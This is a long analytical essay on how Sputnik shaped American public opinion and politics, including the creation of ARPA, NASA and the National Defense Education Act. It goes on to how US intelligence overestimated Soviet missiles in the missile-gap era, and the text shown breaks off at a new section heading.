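The Associated Press sent out the news of Sputnik at half past six in the evening, Washington time, and NBC later interrupted its programmes to play the satellite's signal. Radio amateurs could hear it directly, but most Americans learned of Sputnik from the news, and two months later only about 4% of Americans had seen either Soviet satellite. The broadcast probably did more to create common knowledge than the amateurs' direct reception, because everyone who heard it knew that the country was listening. The next morning the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran three-line headlines across the whole page. According to American Heritage (1997), *Newsweek* threw away 1.3 million printed covers about Detroit's new cars to make room for the satellite.

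The intelligence estimates were secret, so journalists could not have read them. To them the launch looked like something the government had missed, and Ryan and Keeley describe accusations of an "intelligence failure" spreading across the country. The public announcements of 1955 could have prepared an attentive reader for a launch, but American experts had scoffed at the Soviet announcement.

President Eisenhower refused to call the special session, and he turned down a televised speech because he didn't want to seem alarmist. At his press conference on 9 October he said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". He couldn't reveal one of his main reasons for confidence, which was that since 1956 he had been looking at photographs from U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. The flights broke international law, and admitting to them could have wrecked his efforts to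 reach agreements with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He mostly asked the public to trust his military record instead. In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, he was too well informed for the cascade to sway him, but he couldn't share his information.

The photographs might have persuaded fewer people than one would think. By the autumn of 1957 the flights had shown little of Soviet missiles, so American Heritage's claim that the photographs revealed the Soviet disadvantage in ICBMs seems too strong for that date. Even after the flights became public, the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop argued that the planes had covered too little of the country for their pictures to be trustworthy.

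Many politicians had reasons other than the evidence to sound alarmed. Senator Stuart Symington, who demanded the special session, was a possible Democratic candidate for president in 1960. A few Republicans, including Vice President Richard Nixon, blamed the previous president, Harry Truman. Truman blamed Eisenhower in an article that reached the front page of the *New York Times*.

Sounding calm was also politically risky. When Sherman Adams, a White House adviser, said that the United States had no interest in "an outer-space basketball game", Nixon judged the remark disastrous for public opinion. He then told an audience in San Francisco that it would be a great mistake to dismiss the launch as a stunt. Nixon may also have believed this, so his speech doesn't prove that there was a reputational cascade, but he was clearly thinking about how calm would look to the public.

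Nelson Rockefeller fits both accounts. In 1955 he had described the satellite effort as a race for prestige, so he needed no persuading in 1957. Early in 1958, as he prepared for a possible run for president, his family's foundation published an alarming report on defence. He appeared on NBC's *Today*, whose host offered viewers a free copy, and more than 200,000 people asked for one. The launch made it easier for him to act on a belief he already held, and he used it to spread that belief to people who had probably not held it before.

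### What the polls found

In the usual story, the whole country panicked. Ryan and Keeley, for example, write that "Americans panicked". Less than two weeks after the launch, the United States Information Agency, which promoted the country's image abroad, informally analysed public opinion. According to a NASA summary, the agency reported "near-hysteria" at home, which it said was also making friendly countries more worried.

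The polls are hard to reconcile with hysteria. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, presented many of the results at a 1958 meeting recorded in International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), and published a review of the polls in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1960. The first four rows below come from the meeting record, and the last two from *American Heritage*.

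| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Washington and Chicago, after Sputnik 1 | Was it a blow to American prestige? | 50% said yes |
| Gallup, same poll | Who will make the next great advance? | 60% said the United States |
| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune*, in Minnesota | Could the United States launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet success? | 65% said yes |
| Opinion Research Corporation | How does the United States compare with Russia? | 13% said dangerously behind, 36% behind but able to catch up, 46% at least level |
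| Gallup, national, soon after the launch | Who leads in missiles and long-distance rockets? | Half said the Soviets |
| National figure, early 1958 | Could Soviet rockets and missiles wipe out most American cities within hours? | More than a third said yes |

Early polls showed little fear, even though many Americans saw a setback. Half of the Gallup sample saw a blow to American prestige, though the seminar record says "only" half and presents its figures as signs of calm. In the Opinion Research figures, 49% of Americans thought their country was behind. But few people said that the gap was dangerous, and most of the Minnesotans thought the United States could close it within a month. It took almost four months. Michael Neufeld, a curator at the Smithsonian's space museum, says in an article reposted by dannyboston (2017) that concern was not very high at first and that there was "a lot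 of admiration" for what the Soviets had done.

Worry was much higher in the polls about missiles. The early 1958 figure also came after more bad news. Sputnik 2 had gone up in November, newspapers had printed a leaked report warning that the country could soon be "critically vulnerable" to a missile attack, and on 6 December the American Vanguard rocket had exploded on its launch pad in front of television cameras. Worry may have grown because people kept hearing about the danger, as in a cascade, or because they had more evidence of it.

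It is also unclear how much of this worry was new, because neither poll can be compared with answers to the same question from before the launch. Eisenhower's approval rating fell from almost 80% in late 1956 to about 50% in late 1957, but this is a poor measure of the launch's effect because he had also sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, in September 1957 to enforce the desegregation of a school.

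The best comparison of opinion before and after the launch comes from two University of Michigan surveys. Some months before Sputnik, the university interviewed 1,919 adults in person, in homes sampled at random from areas across the country, and included questions about earth satellites (Withey and Davis 1984, *News Media Study, 1957*). About six months after the launch, its Survey Research Center repeated roughly a quarter of the original survey in the *Survey of Consumer Attitudes and Behavior, Spring 1958*. Before the launch, 54% of adults knew nothing of earth satellites. Within a month of it, that share had fallen below 10%. The change may be a little smaller than it looks, because the university preferred to interview the husband in each family for the second survey, and men knew more about satellites than women did.

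People learned that the satellite existed without learning much about it. In a survey in Baltimore, only about 17% had a realistic idea of what an earth satellite was, and the figure barely rose after Sputnik despite all the coverage. Asked how the Russians had managed it, 54% did not know, 25% said the Russians try harder and 10% said they are simply better at that kind of thing. Almost every American could now assume that other Americans had heard of Sputnik, but very few could work out what it implied about missiles. People in that position have little choice but to rely on what others seem to think.

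Michael mainly concluded that politicians and journalists thought the public was much more aroused than it was. According to the seminar record, "if there was any trauma", it was in Washington, where officials took their cue from the newspapers. He contrasted the *New York Times*, which ran a huge headline, with the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, which ran a short article on page three, and judged that most Americans' reaction was closer to the *Sentinel*'s. The historian Kim McQuaid similarly argued in 2007 that alarm was strongest among politicians and the press. The polls support this account better than the story of mass panic, at least for the first weeks, though even then the political analyst Samuel Lubell sensed that people in New Jersey had misgivings beneath their apparent unconcern.

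Officials who worried about prestige abroad had better evidence. Gallup found that American prestige had fallen in six of seven foreign cities, according to The Globalist's *America and Sputnik Losing Face*.

Michael's finding suggests that, in 1957, legislators like the ten in the example could have acted together even though few voters were frightened. A legislator who wrongly thinks that voters are frightened will expect her colleagues to respond to them. If her colleagues make the same mistake, all ten can act together. Their belief isn't common knowledge, because nobody can know something that is false, but a shared mistake coordinates people just as well. A government can therefore mobilise after an event that taught its experts little and left most of its citizens fairly calm.

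### Sputnik moments that moved few people

The ICBM test that the Soviet Union announced on 26 August 1957 mattered far more militarily than Sputnik, a small radio transmitter in orbit. The press reported the announcement widely, but it caused no public uproar like the one over Sputnik in October.

Chwe's argument may explain why. In August the public had only the Soviet government's word, which the CIA could not confirm. A legislator might have believed the announcement and still doubted that his colleagues did. In October amateurs around the world could hear the satellite for themselves, so nobody could plausibly doubt it or suppose that others did. The comparison is only suggestive, because the events also differed in other ways. An artificial moon was new and easy to picture, and the August announcement may have prepared people to infer that a missile had launched it.

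An event can also be public and undisputed without causing a crisis. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats, such as beating people at chess and Go, creating art and driving cars, that people once thought would show that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, was close. AI systems went on to do these things, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. Everyone could see the results, but people had never widely agreed on what they would mean.

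Speeches can also make a message common knowledge. In a televised address to Congress in January 2011, President Obama said that this was "our generation's Sputnik moment". But no new event had prompted the speech, and it gave legislators who doubted that the other party would cooperate no reason to change their minds. No response on the scale of 1958 followed.

In 2021 General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, said that China's test of a hypersonic weapon was "very close" to a Sputnik moment. Such weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. William Hartung, writing for the website Defense One, replied that the missile had missed its target by 24 miles and that the test should have been no great surprise, because China had worked on the technology for a long time. The public took less notice of the test than it had of Sputnik,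 perhaps because people could neither see nor hear the Chinese vehicle and had to take the government's word for what it did. Hartung's points don't explain the difference, since experts had also expected a satellite in 1957 and Sputnik had no target to hit.

The same test is first on a list by Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which sells software to the American military. *Shyam Sankar's Four 'Sputnik Moments'*, by CDR Salamander, transcribes part of a March 2026 interview in which Sankar complains that the United States should have had four Sputnik moments in about four years and has had none. The other three items on his list are Russia's ability to keep fighting, the threat that Yemen's Houthi movement poses to world trade and American forces, and the use of ten years' worth of munitions in ten weeks. These three unfolded over weeks or years, so there was no single day when everyone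 learned of them.

Sankar had a book coming out called *Mobilize*, about rebuilding American arms production, and his company would benefit if the country took the book's advice. This interest doesn't make him wrong, but it makes him an availability entrepreneur in Kuran and Sunstein's sense. He also doesn't measure the response. He complains that none of the four brought the clarity that Sputnik brought to "the mind of the American people", but the polls of 1957 suggest that Sputnik brought less of it than he assumes.

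Later events may also have had to be larger to get the same attention. A July 1959 US government review of opinion abroad, which NASA has published, judged that only "the most massive or spectacular successes" in space were likely to change people's views much. By then people mostly expected the United States and the Soviet Union to stay close, with each leading at times.

### Why the famous cases mislead

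If a Sputnik moment has to include a national effort to catch up, a list of Sputnik moments will leave out every leap that prompted no such effort. Looser definitions have the same problem to a lesser degree, because people remember and name the events that got a response.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 similar-sized shocks mobilised a government, and that commentators later called 18 of those 20 Sputnik moments, along with 8 of the other 80. Anyone who studied only the 26 labelled events would find that 69% had mobilised a government, compared with 20% of all the shocks. The August announcement is easy to leave out of such a study because nobody named anything after it.

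Officials and executives who call something a "Sputnik moment" to demand a response create the opposite bias, because they mostly do so when they think the response has been too small. If Sankar's list were the sample and his account of it were right, the success rate would be zero out of four.

A fairer sample would be chosen without regard to the response, for example by including every major rocket launch or test by a rival that became public. The August announcement, Sputnik and the Chinese test would all qualify, but only Sputnik clearly mobilised a country. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate. It is also hard to judge fairly which tests were major when one already knows which of them caused an uproar.

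## How measures already drafted became the response to Sputnik

When politicians in Washington felt they had to respond to Sputnik, they mostly chose ideas that people had been promoting for years. Some of these ideas had little to do with satellites.

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a general explanation for this in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, he pictured policymaking as three streams: problems that worry people, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and shifts in the public mood. The streams usually run separately. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, and for a short time advocates can join them by attaching a prepared proposal to a newly urgent problem.

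Kingdon was building on the "garbage can" model of how organisations make choices, which Cohen, March and Olsen published in 1972. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes their description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". An official who has wanted a new agency for five years already has the idea when a satellite goes up, and the satellite gives him a problem that the agency can be said to solve.

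Howlett (2016) warns that Kingdon's model is overwhelmingly about how subjects reach the agenda and can't simply be applied to the later stages of policymaking. A bill can reach the agenda and then die in committee, or pass in a form its sponsors didn't want. The model predicts that the measures of 1958 should have recognisable predecessors, but not which measures would become law.

### Johnson's hearings

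Senator Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic majority leader, chaired the Senate's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, which dated from the Korean War and had been idle for some years. His aides later disagreed about how quickly he saw the opportunity. Glen Wilson said that Johnson began planning an inquiry on the night of the launch, an account that American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* follows. George Reedy said that he let the matter "vegetate" for about two weeks and doubted that Johnson gave it much attention either.

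Both men's accounts appear in NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998), the record of a 1992 workshop with seven people who had worked on the space legislation. Johnson's staff and the Defense Department were in contact by 7 October, so Wilson is probably right about the inquiry. Reedy may still be right that its political possibilities became clear only later. He credited a visit from Charles Brewton, a former Senate aide, who told him that the issue could "clobber the Republicans" and make Johnson president. Reedy stayed up most of the night reading about space, and on 17 October he wrote Johnson a memo that recommended presenting the facts to the public without hysteria or partisanship.

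Johnson and Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, gave the inquiry to Johnson's subcommittee partly to keep it away from Stuart Symington, whom they considered too partisan. The hearings opened on 25 November. The subcommittee heard 73 witnesses and printed 2,376 pages of testimony.

On 23 January 1958 Johnson presented the members' unanimous recommendations: a rocket engine with a million pounds of thrust, more money for research, and either better management of research within the Defense Department or a new independent agency. The last recommendation left the most contentious question open. The hearings did more to establish the need for action and give proposals an audience than to choose between them.

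### ARPA: a new agency that lost its first job

Of the main measures, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) had the shortest history before Sputnik. Scientists had spent years pressing for changes in how the Defense Department organised its research, and the armed services were competing for control of missiles and space. But the agency was largely the work of Neil McElroy, who became defense secretary five days after the launch. He wanted a single office to run space and missile-defence projects so that the services could not each start their own.

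McElroy announced his plan for the agency on 15 November. After some confusion over the legal route, Congress added a clause to a military construction bill rather than creating the agency by statute. The clause allowed the secretary to undertake advanced projects, with authority over space projects for one year only. According to DARPA's *ARPA is born*, McElroy issued the directive establishing the agency on 7 February 1958, five days before the bill authorising it became law.

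The armed services disliked the new agency, ARPA, and the Defense Department placated them by keeping it small and giving it no laboratories of its own. By 1960 NASA and the services had taken over most of its space projects. ARPA continued to work on missile defence, the detection of nuclear tests and materials research. Sputnik therefore explains when ARPA was founded much better than it explains the agency's later work.

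### NASA: an old agency with a new purpose

NASA grew out of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's aircraft research agency. Paul Dembling, NACA's general counsel, recalled that the agency was already spending about a quarter of its budget on space research when Sputnik went up, but was afraid to say so publicly because Congress might object. After the launch, this research became NACA's strongest claim to run the space programme.

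At the end of 1957 nobody had settled whether civilians or the military should run that programme. On 5 March 1958 a presidential committee chaired by Nelson Rockefeller recommended a civilian programme built on NACA, and Eisenhower agreed. He sent a proposal to Congress on 2 April and signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July. The main dispute was over a powerful policy board that the Senate wanted and the White House thought would usurp the president's authority. Johnson and Eisenhower settled it in person on 7 July by making the president its chairman.

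Reedy remembered Eisenhower as very reluctant. He thought the president feared an agency that could get out of control and wanted to keep space under the military as far as possible. The dispute over the board supports the first point, but the second is hard to reconcile with the bill Eisenhower sent to Congress, which put space under a civilian agency except for defence work. Willis Shapley, who had worked in the Budget Bureau, said he never heard anyone there treat the matter as partisan. Gerald Siegel, another Johnson aide, conceded that he had recently discovered "a great deal of readiness" in the executive branch.

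Eisenhower objected more consistently to the scale of the response. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2023) quote the historian Walter McDougall's judgement that Eisenhower's early efforts kept the United States "a leader, not the leader" in space. In his farewell speech, Eisenhower warned about the military-industrial complex and also warned that a "scientific-technological elite" could capture public policy. In *Evaluation of research and evolution of science indicators*, Leydesdorff (2009) connects this second warning to the pressure scientists and the military put on him for more research money after Sputnik.

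### The education act

Supporters of federal aid to schools had been losing for a decade. The Senate had passed education bills in each of the last three Congresses, but all of them had died in the House, according to a Senate web page quoted by STS Infrastructures. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, explained the deadlock in an interview, the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983). Business groups feared higher taxes and federal control of local schools. Opponents could also stop a bill by raising one of what McClure called the three Rs, "Reds, race, and religion". An amendment against racial discrimination or an argument about money for Catholic schools was usually enough to kill it.

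The Eisenhower administration had been working on a narrower problem, the shortage of scientists and engineers. Johanningmeier (2012), in *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration*, argues that the familiar story in which Sputnik led to the education act hides this work. In 1953 Eisenhower set up a committee on the shortage, and it reported in 1955. Two more committees followed in 1956, one on the same shortage and the other on education after high school.

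The committees attributed much of the shortage to causes that had nothing to do with the Soviet Union. Americans had had few children during the 1930s, so over the coming decade the labour force would lose about 750,000 men aged 25 to 34. Many able students also stopped studying. In one study of 10,830 students fully qualified for college, 42% of the boys and 58% of the girls did not go on to full-time study. The committees wanted employers and universities to stop turning away women and minorities.

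After Sputnik, McClure wrote a memo to his chairman, Senator Lister Hill of Alabama, urging him to use the launch to win federal aid for education. The Senate page quoted by STS Infrastructures dates the memo to launch day. McClure's account suggests November, because he remembered the staff finishing their list of proposals in mid-December, three or four weeks after they started.

Accounts also differ on whether a bill already existed. The Senate's short biography, *Stewart E. McClure*, says McClure suggested that a bill "currently being considered" would do better as a defence measure. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center also says that Hill and his co-author, Representative Carl Elliott, renamed an education bill. McClure, however, recalled that the committee's staff asked scientific societies, engineers, language teachers and others what they wanted, then met Elliott's staff in Montgomery,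 Alabama, to draft the essentials of a new bill.

McClure's version seems more likely, because the earlier Senate campaigns had mainly been for school buildings and teachers' salaries, and the 1958 act was mostly about other things. He was recalling events from 25 years before and was proud of his part in them, but he gave most of the credit for the act's contents to other people. In October 1957 there was a stock of proposals with lobbies behind them, and there were two sponsors who had wanted federal aid for years. Elliott had entered Congress hoping to create scholarships, according to WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, and his education bills had kept stalling.

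The defence label helped supporters counter the old objections. McClure invented the title National Defense Education Act, which he called "God-awful", and asked, "How could you attack it?" When opponents brought up socialism, supporters could cite the favourable testimony of Edward Teller, the physicist known for his work on the hydrogen bomb. Administration officials had consulted many of the same people, so their bill was similar, and the committee combined the two.

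Supporters still had to make concessions. In the House, Elliott and his allies let their opponents defeat the scholarships but kept the loans, and the rest of the bill then passed easily. Congress also forbade federal officials to control what schools taught, in a clause that Today in Civil Liberties History reproduces. A Republican staff member, hoping to impress the anti-communist senator Barry Goldwater, had a loyalty oath added at the last minute. The oath caused an uproar at universities.

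Critics and supporters of the law largely agree that its backers used Sputnik to sell it as a defence measure. FEE, a libertarian foundation that opposes federal involvement in schools, says that members of Congress recognised the defence rationale as only a "sales argument". McClure, who supported the law, thought the purpose of education was to develop the human spirit, "not to build cannons and battleships".

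### What the measures cost

| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA | $520 million at its start in 1958 | $186 million after it lost its space projects |
| NASA | $744 million in 1961 | $5.9 billion in 1966 |
| Education act | $183 million in 1959 | $222 million in 1960 |
| Research and development by the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA | Under $5 billion in 1959 | Over $13 billion in 1964 |

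The NASA figures are from Kantor and Whalley. The education figures are less certain and come from Wikipedia's article *National Defense Education Act*, which puts the total at over a billion dollars.

Part of ARPA's first budget was transferred from existing programmes. Shapley recalled that Eisenhower had decided in about late 1956 to go all out on ballistic missiles, so large sums were already being spent on rockets when Sputnik went up. He thought this earlier effort gave officials a template.

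Congress increased the National Science Foundation's budget by 271% in a year without having to create a new agency or programme. President Truman had vetoed the first act to create the foundation in 1947, but it was founded in 1950 and by 1957 was an established channel for research money. It is unclear from the 271% figure how much of the increase would have come without Sputnik.

The largest sums came later. If research and development spending at the three agencies in the last row had followed its 1955 to 1959 trend, it would have reached roughly $6 billion in 1964, less than half the actual figure. Sputnik does not explain the whole difference. President Kennedy announced the goal of a moon landing in May 1961, a few weeks after the Soviet Union had put the first man in space, and NASA's budget then grew eightfold in five years.

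### How much Sputnik caused

The usual account is that Sputnik caused these measures. DocsTeach, a teaching site run by the US National Archives, describes the competition with the Soviet Union and says that "as a result" Congress passed the space and education acts. But the measures' long histories might suggest that they would have come anyway.

A proposal can exist for years without getting enough votes, so the existence of a draft doesn't show that the shock was unimportant. The education act is the best example. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating chances from a short record, gives something that has failed three times out of three a one in five chance of succeeding on the next try. The rule ignores everything specific about Congress, but a long record of failure is still a reason to think that the shock mattered more. General aid to schools continued to have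 trouble afterwards. McClure said that no education bill passed while Kennedy was president, and the big breakthrough came only in 1965.

Sputnik probably had more effect on when the space agency was created and how large it became than on whether it was created. Siegel thought that without Johnson there would have been no Space Act in 1958, though there might have been one in 1959 or 1960. Guyford Stever, an engineer who had advised the Air Force, believed that a satellite was inevitable once there were ballistic missiles. He also thought that if the United States had launched first, its space programme would have been smaller, because nobody would have been very excited about it.

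Reedy went further, arguing that without Johnson the launch could well have led to a larger missile programme and much less exploration of space. This is plausible, because the military had rockets and plans of its own. But Johnson's presidential library co-organised the workshop, his foundation paid for it, and three of the seven participants had been on his staff, which gave them reason to remember him as indispensable. Johnson was also not alone in pushing for stronger civilian science. Eisenhower had begun to strengthen it by November 1957, when he announced that he would appoint a science adviser.

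Sputnik also affected the content of the laws. Before the launch, the education lobby mainly wanted classrooms and better pay. Afterwards it got money for science, mathematics and foreign languages, because the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead in those subjects.

### Whether a misread event leads to waste

People may have drawn the wrong lesson from Sputnik without wasting the money they spent in response. Whether a programme is worth its cost depends on what it does, which may have little to do with the event that got it through Congress. The administration's committees had found a shortage of scientists before Sputnik was launched. If they were right, the education act could be useful even if the satellite was no evidence at all about American schools.

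Space spending is the best measured of the programmes. Kantor and Whalley studied its effect on manufacturing in large urban counties of the United States from 1947 to 1992. They couldn't just compare places with and without NASA contracts, because NASA may have chosen firms that were going to grow anyway. So they took the CIA's declassified estimates of Soviet space technology and searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies, to find which industries in which counties already had skills that a space programme would need. They then compared how these industries and others developed before and after the space race began.

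The two groups had followed similar trends before the space race. Once it began, the industries with space-related skills received more NASA money, and their output, employment and investment grew faster. In the 2023 draft, each dollar paid to NASA contractors was associated with about $1.60 of extra manufacturing value added, close to what other studies find for ordinary government spending. Kantor and Whalley found no sign that NASA's contractors made neighbouring firms more productive. They caution that they could have missed benefits outside manufacturing or abroad, and the effects of NASA's own laboratories and its work with universities.

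Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, the published version, describe the economic effects as "only modest". That is a poor result for anyone who wants a new moonshot to raise growth, but it suggests the money was not simply wasted. Growth was not the main aim. Kantor told Florida State University News' *Florida State University researcher provides new insight into economic outcomes* (2026) that the geopolitical benefits were real, though the study did not try to measure them. Most of the spending the study covers came after 1961, so it is a better test of Kennedy's moon programme than of the decisions made in 1958.

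The education act is harder to assess. More science graduates after 1958 would not show that the act had worked, because the administration already expected college enrolment to grow by half between the mid-1950s and the mid-1960s. School science was also changing. Before the mid-1950s, high schools taught the science of household appliances, which the historian John Rudolph calls "refrigerator physics", and scientists were pressing for more experiments and data analysis. *Astronomy* does not settle what triggered the reforms that followed. A good study would need to compare similar students or schools that received different amounts of money under the act.

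Speed can also cause waste. Reedy admitted to "a little uneasiness" that the space programme had gone too fast, and wondered whether the country would have lost anything by moving at the pace of ordinary scientific research. He remembered that within a few years its supporters were looking for excuses, such as frying pans, to justify it. His doubts are more persuasive than an opponent's would be, because he had helped to start the programme. Proposals that people have worked on for years should carry less of this risk, though advocates in a hurry may pass an old idea without checking whether it fits the new problem.

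### What got through the window

Most of the measures that succeeded in 1958 had a good deal of preparation behind them. NACA already had staff and laboratories doing space research, and within a few weeks the education lobbies could tell Hill's staff what they wanted. ARPA is a partial exception because McElroy had to improvise its legal basis, but as a cabinet member he had the authority to set it up himself.

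The bills also had powerful sponsors. Johnson ran the Senate, Hill chaired its committee that handled education, and Elliott chaired the matching subcommittee in the House. Eisenhower was willing to sign all of the bills, though he wanted less than Congress did.

Even a well-prepared measure with sponsors needed a plausible link to Sputnik. The Senate had spent years on aid for school construction, the trade unions wanted the jobs, and Eisenhower had proposed a version. Crowded classrooms were arguably a more pressing problem for most families than a shortage of physicists. But it was hard to claim that more classrooms would help the country catch up with the Soviet Union in space, and the National Defense Education Act did not include a general programme to build them.

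## The missile gap: how the estimates went wrong and what they led to

In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had four. By then the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in ICBMs, had shaped American arguments about defence for more than three years and been a major issue in a presidential election.

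The Sputniks had shown how powerful Soviet rockets were but not how many the government would order, so analysts had to estimate that number by other means.

### What the Soviets could build and what they would build

The first row below comes from the CIA's special estimate of December 1957, the second from its *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, and the September 1961 row from its *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The other figures come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history that compares the forecasts with the agency's later count.

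| Estimate | What the Soviets could build | What the agencies expected or, in the last row, later counted |
|---|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57, December 1957 | 100 ICBMs about a year after the first 10, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| NIE 11-5-58, 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962 | 10 prototypes during 1959 |
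| NIE 11-8-59, February 1960 | – | 35 on launchers in mid-1960, 140-200 in mid-1961, 350-450 in mid-1963 |
| NIE 11-8-60, August 1960 | – | 400 in mid-1963 |
| NIE 11-8-61, June 1961 | – | 50-100 in mid-1961, 150-300 in mid-1963 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61, September 1961 | 100 or possibly 150 more launchers a year from about 1963 | 10-25 launchers at the time, 75-125 in mid-1963 |
| Later count | – | 4 launchers in mid-1960 and in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962, 91 in mid-1963 |

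The arbitrary figures of 100 and 500 in the first two estimates describe what Soviet industry could do, but readers could easily mistake them for forecasts. In a critical 1983 history of the gap, reprinted as a chapter in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes one estimate of November 1957 as stating that the Soviets "could have" 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. A few pages later, he describes it as projecting that they "would have" them.

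The gap came from comparing this Soviet maximum of 500 missiles with American plans. According to Kaplan, the United States was due to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961, so the Soviet figure was almost eight times the American one for 1961. But the comparison set what Soviet factories could produce against what the American government intended to buy, and any country would seem to be falling behind if measured that way.

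In the estimate of February 1960 the agencies tried to fix this by forecasting what the Soviets would probably deploy, and by counting only missiles on launchers, since a missile without a launcher is no immediate threat. The new method was better, but it also gave the administration a more convenient answer, so it was bound to look suspicious. The defense secretary had told Congress in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said that there was no gap, because the agencies now looked at what the Soviets intended to do. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by announcing that the senators would "interrogate" Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, about why the method had changed. Dulles replied, correctly, that new evidence had come in as well.

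The better method also greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force. The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The June 1961 estimate was still at least 12 times too high, even though the agencies were by then estimating the current force rather than a future one.

### How the error built up

American intelligence overestimated Soviet bombers before it overestimated Soviet missiles. In July 1955 American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bison bombers. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many, that their factory would become more efficient as quickly as American aircraft companies had, and that a second factory would follow. By 1956 the agencies were forecasting 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years. CIA economists then noticed that the serial numbers on the planes' tails ran from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and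 30 to 34, with no numbers in between, because the factory was making bombers in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed.

Kaplan argues that Sputnik rescued the Air Force from this embarrassment. Its analysts could now explain their failed bomber forecast by saying that the Soviets had chosen missiles instead, and they "essentially changed 'bombers' to 'ICBMs'" while keeping the number 500. He relies largely on interviews for this, and the matching figure may be partly a coincidence, since 500 is an obvious round number. But the idea that the Soviets had given up bombers for missiles did influence the estimates. Howard Stoertz, who had worked on them, listed it among the influences in a 1968 paper, part of the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

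In December 1957 the agencies also thought that the Soviet missile programme might be a "crash" effort that took priority over everything else. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft knew of 10 Soviet ICBM tests and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the pace was "deliberate", and the agencies dropped the idea of a crash programme. But the panel still thought that the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

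The agencies kept expecting a large force mainly because the Soviets kept testing the rocket that had launched the Sputniks, which American analysts called the SS-6. It flew well, and the analysts assumed that nobody would keep testing a good missile without deploying it widely. But the SS-6 was huge, needed railway tracks to its launch pad, and used a fuel that could not stay in the tank for long. In about 1958 the Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. They still wanted the SS-6 for their space programme, so they had reason to keep testing and improving it even without deploying it widely.

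In February 1961 the agencies still had very little evidence about Soviet missile production and deployment. Sherman Kent, whose board drafted the estimates, called the evidence "fragmentary and equivocal" in a briefing note he dictated that month. He would have preferred to give no numbers, but he thought the threat too serious for the agencies to stay silent. Military planners needed a figure, and a guess from Kent's board became an official estimate.

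Air Force analysts filled some of the gaps with American experience. They measured the floor space of Soviet factories in U-2 photographs, assumed that the Soviets used it efficiently, and applied an American learning curve. The February 1960 estimate ranged from the output of one missile plant to that of two. This method could show how many missiles a well-run factory could make, but not whether anyone had ordered them.

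Another use of American experience pointed to a much smaller Soviet force. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles and worked out that a Soviet force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. His analysts could find no sign of activity on that scale. According to Parkinson and Potter, the CIA could blame the lack of visible launch sites on the U-2's limited reach, but it could not explain the missing workers and factories. The agency still kept its high forecast.

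Where American analysts lacked evidence, they relied partly on Khrushchev's own claims. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. A 1960 update of the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* was more careful but still relied on his claim. The agencies admitted that an "exhaustive re-examination" had not established how many missiles the Soviets were making or found any launching site outside the test range. They believed in mass production because of the time since the first tests, the tests' success and their increasing pace, which they wrote "lend credibility" to Khrushchev's claim. The claim should have counted for almost nothing, because a leader who wanted to look strong would have made it whether or not it was true.

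### Failing to find missiles

Analysts found it hard to decide how much to infer from the lack of launch sites in U-2 photographs. Suppose the Soviets had 200 launchers in 25 complexes of eight, the size of complex that the Americans later found, placed at random across the likely areas. If the photographs covered 5% of those areas (an invented figure), there would be a 28% chance that they showed none of the complexes. An analyst who saw no sites should have lowered his estimate somewhat, but he could not have ruled out a large force.

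An analyst who suspected concealment had no reason to lower the estimate. Officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, said the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. If the Soviets could hide missiles perfectly, empty photographs would be just as likely with 200 launchers as with none, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.

### Whose numbers served whom

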